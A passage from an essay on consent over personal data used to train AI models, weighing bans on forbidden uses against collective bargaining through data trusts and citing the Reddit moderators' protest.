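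But a ban covers only the uses its drafters anticipated. The European ban doesn't cover selfies that people upload themselves. A list of forbidden uses would have done little for Pokémon Go players in 2021 unless it had included military drone navigation. Such a list will always lag behind the uses of general-purpose models. A ban also prevents people who understand the risk from accepting it, though this matters less when the finished product would mostly affect others.

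### Bargaining together

An individual user has little bargaining power because one selfie is worth almost nothing to a company that has millions. Users might get better terms if they agreed as a group to withhold their selfies until the company offered them, just as the two siblings would each have gained if both had refused to sell their health data.

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed *data trusts* in 2019. Members would hand their data rights to a trustee with a legal duty to act for them. People could choose among trusts with different policies. For example, one might allow only medical research, while another might sell to anyone at the best price. The trustee could read the terms, check what the company did, and withdraw everyone's data at once. This would remove much of the ignorance that makes individual consent doubtful.

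People have already tried less formal kinds of collective pressure. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) mentions the moderators who closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public in protest at the company's new dealings with AI firms. The paper argues that informed consent is only a step towards *agency*, the ability to influence what comes of taking part. The moderators were informed, and they acted together on a scale that no photo app's users have matched, but Reddit still licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024.

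A trust with legal powers would be harder to ignore, but it would need members, and as with the switch, most people won't sign up if they have to. If a tenth of the photo app's 10 million users joined, the trust could withdraw their photos, but the company could still train on photos from the other 9 million. If the law enrolled everyone automatically, the trustee could bargain for all 10 million, but 80 per cent of them might never have heard of it.
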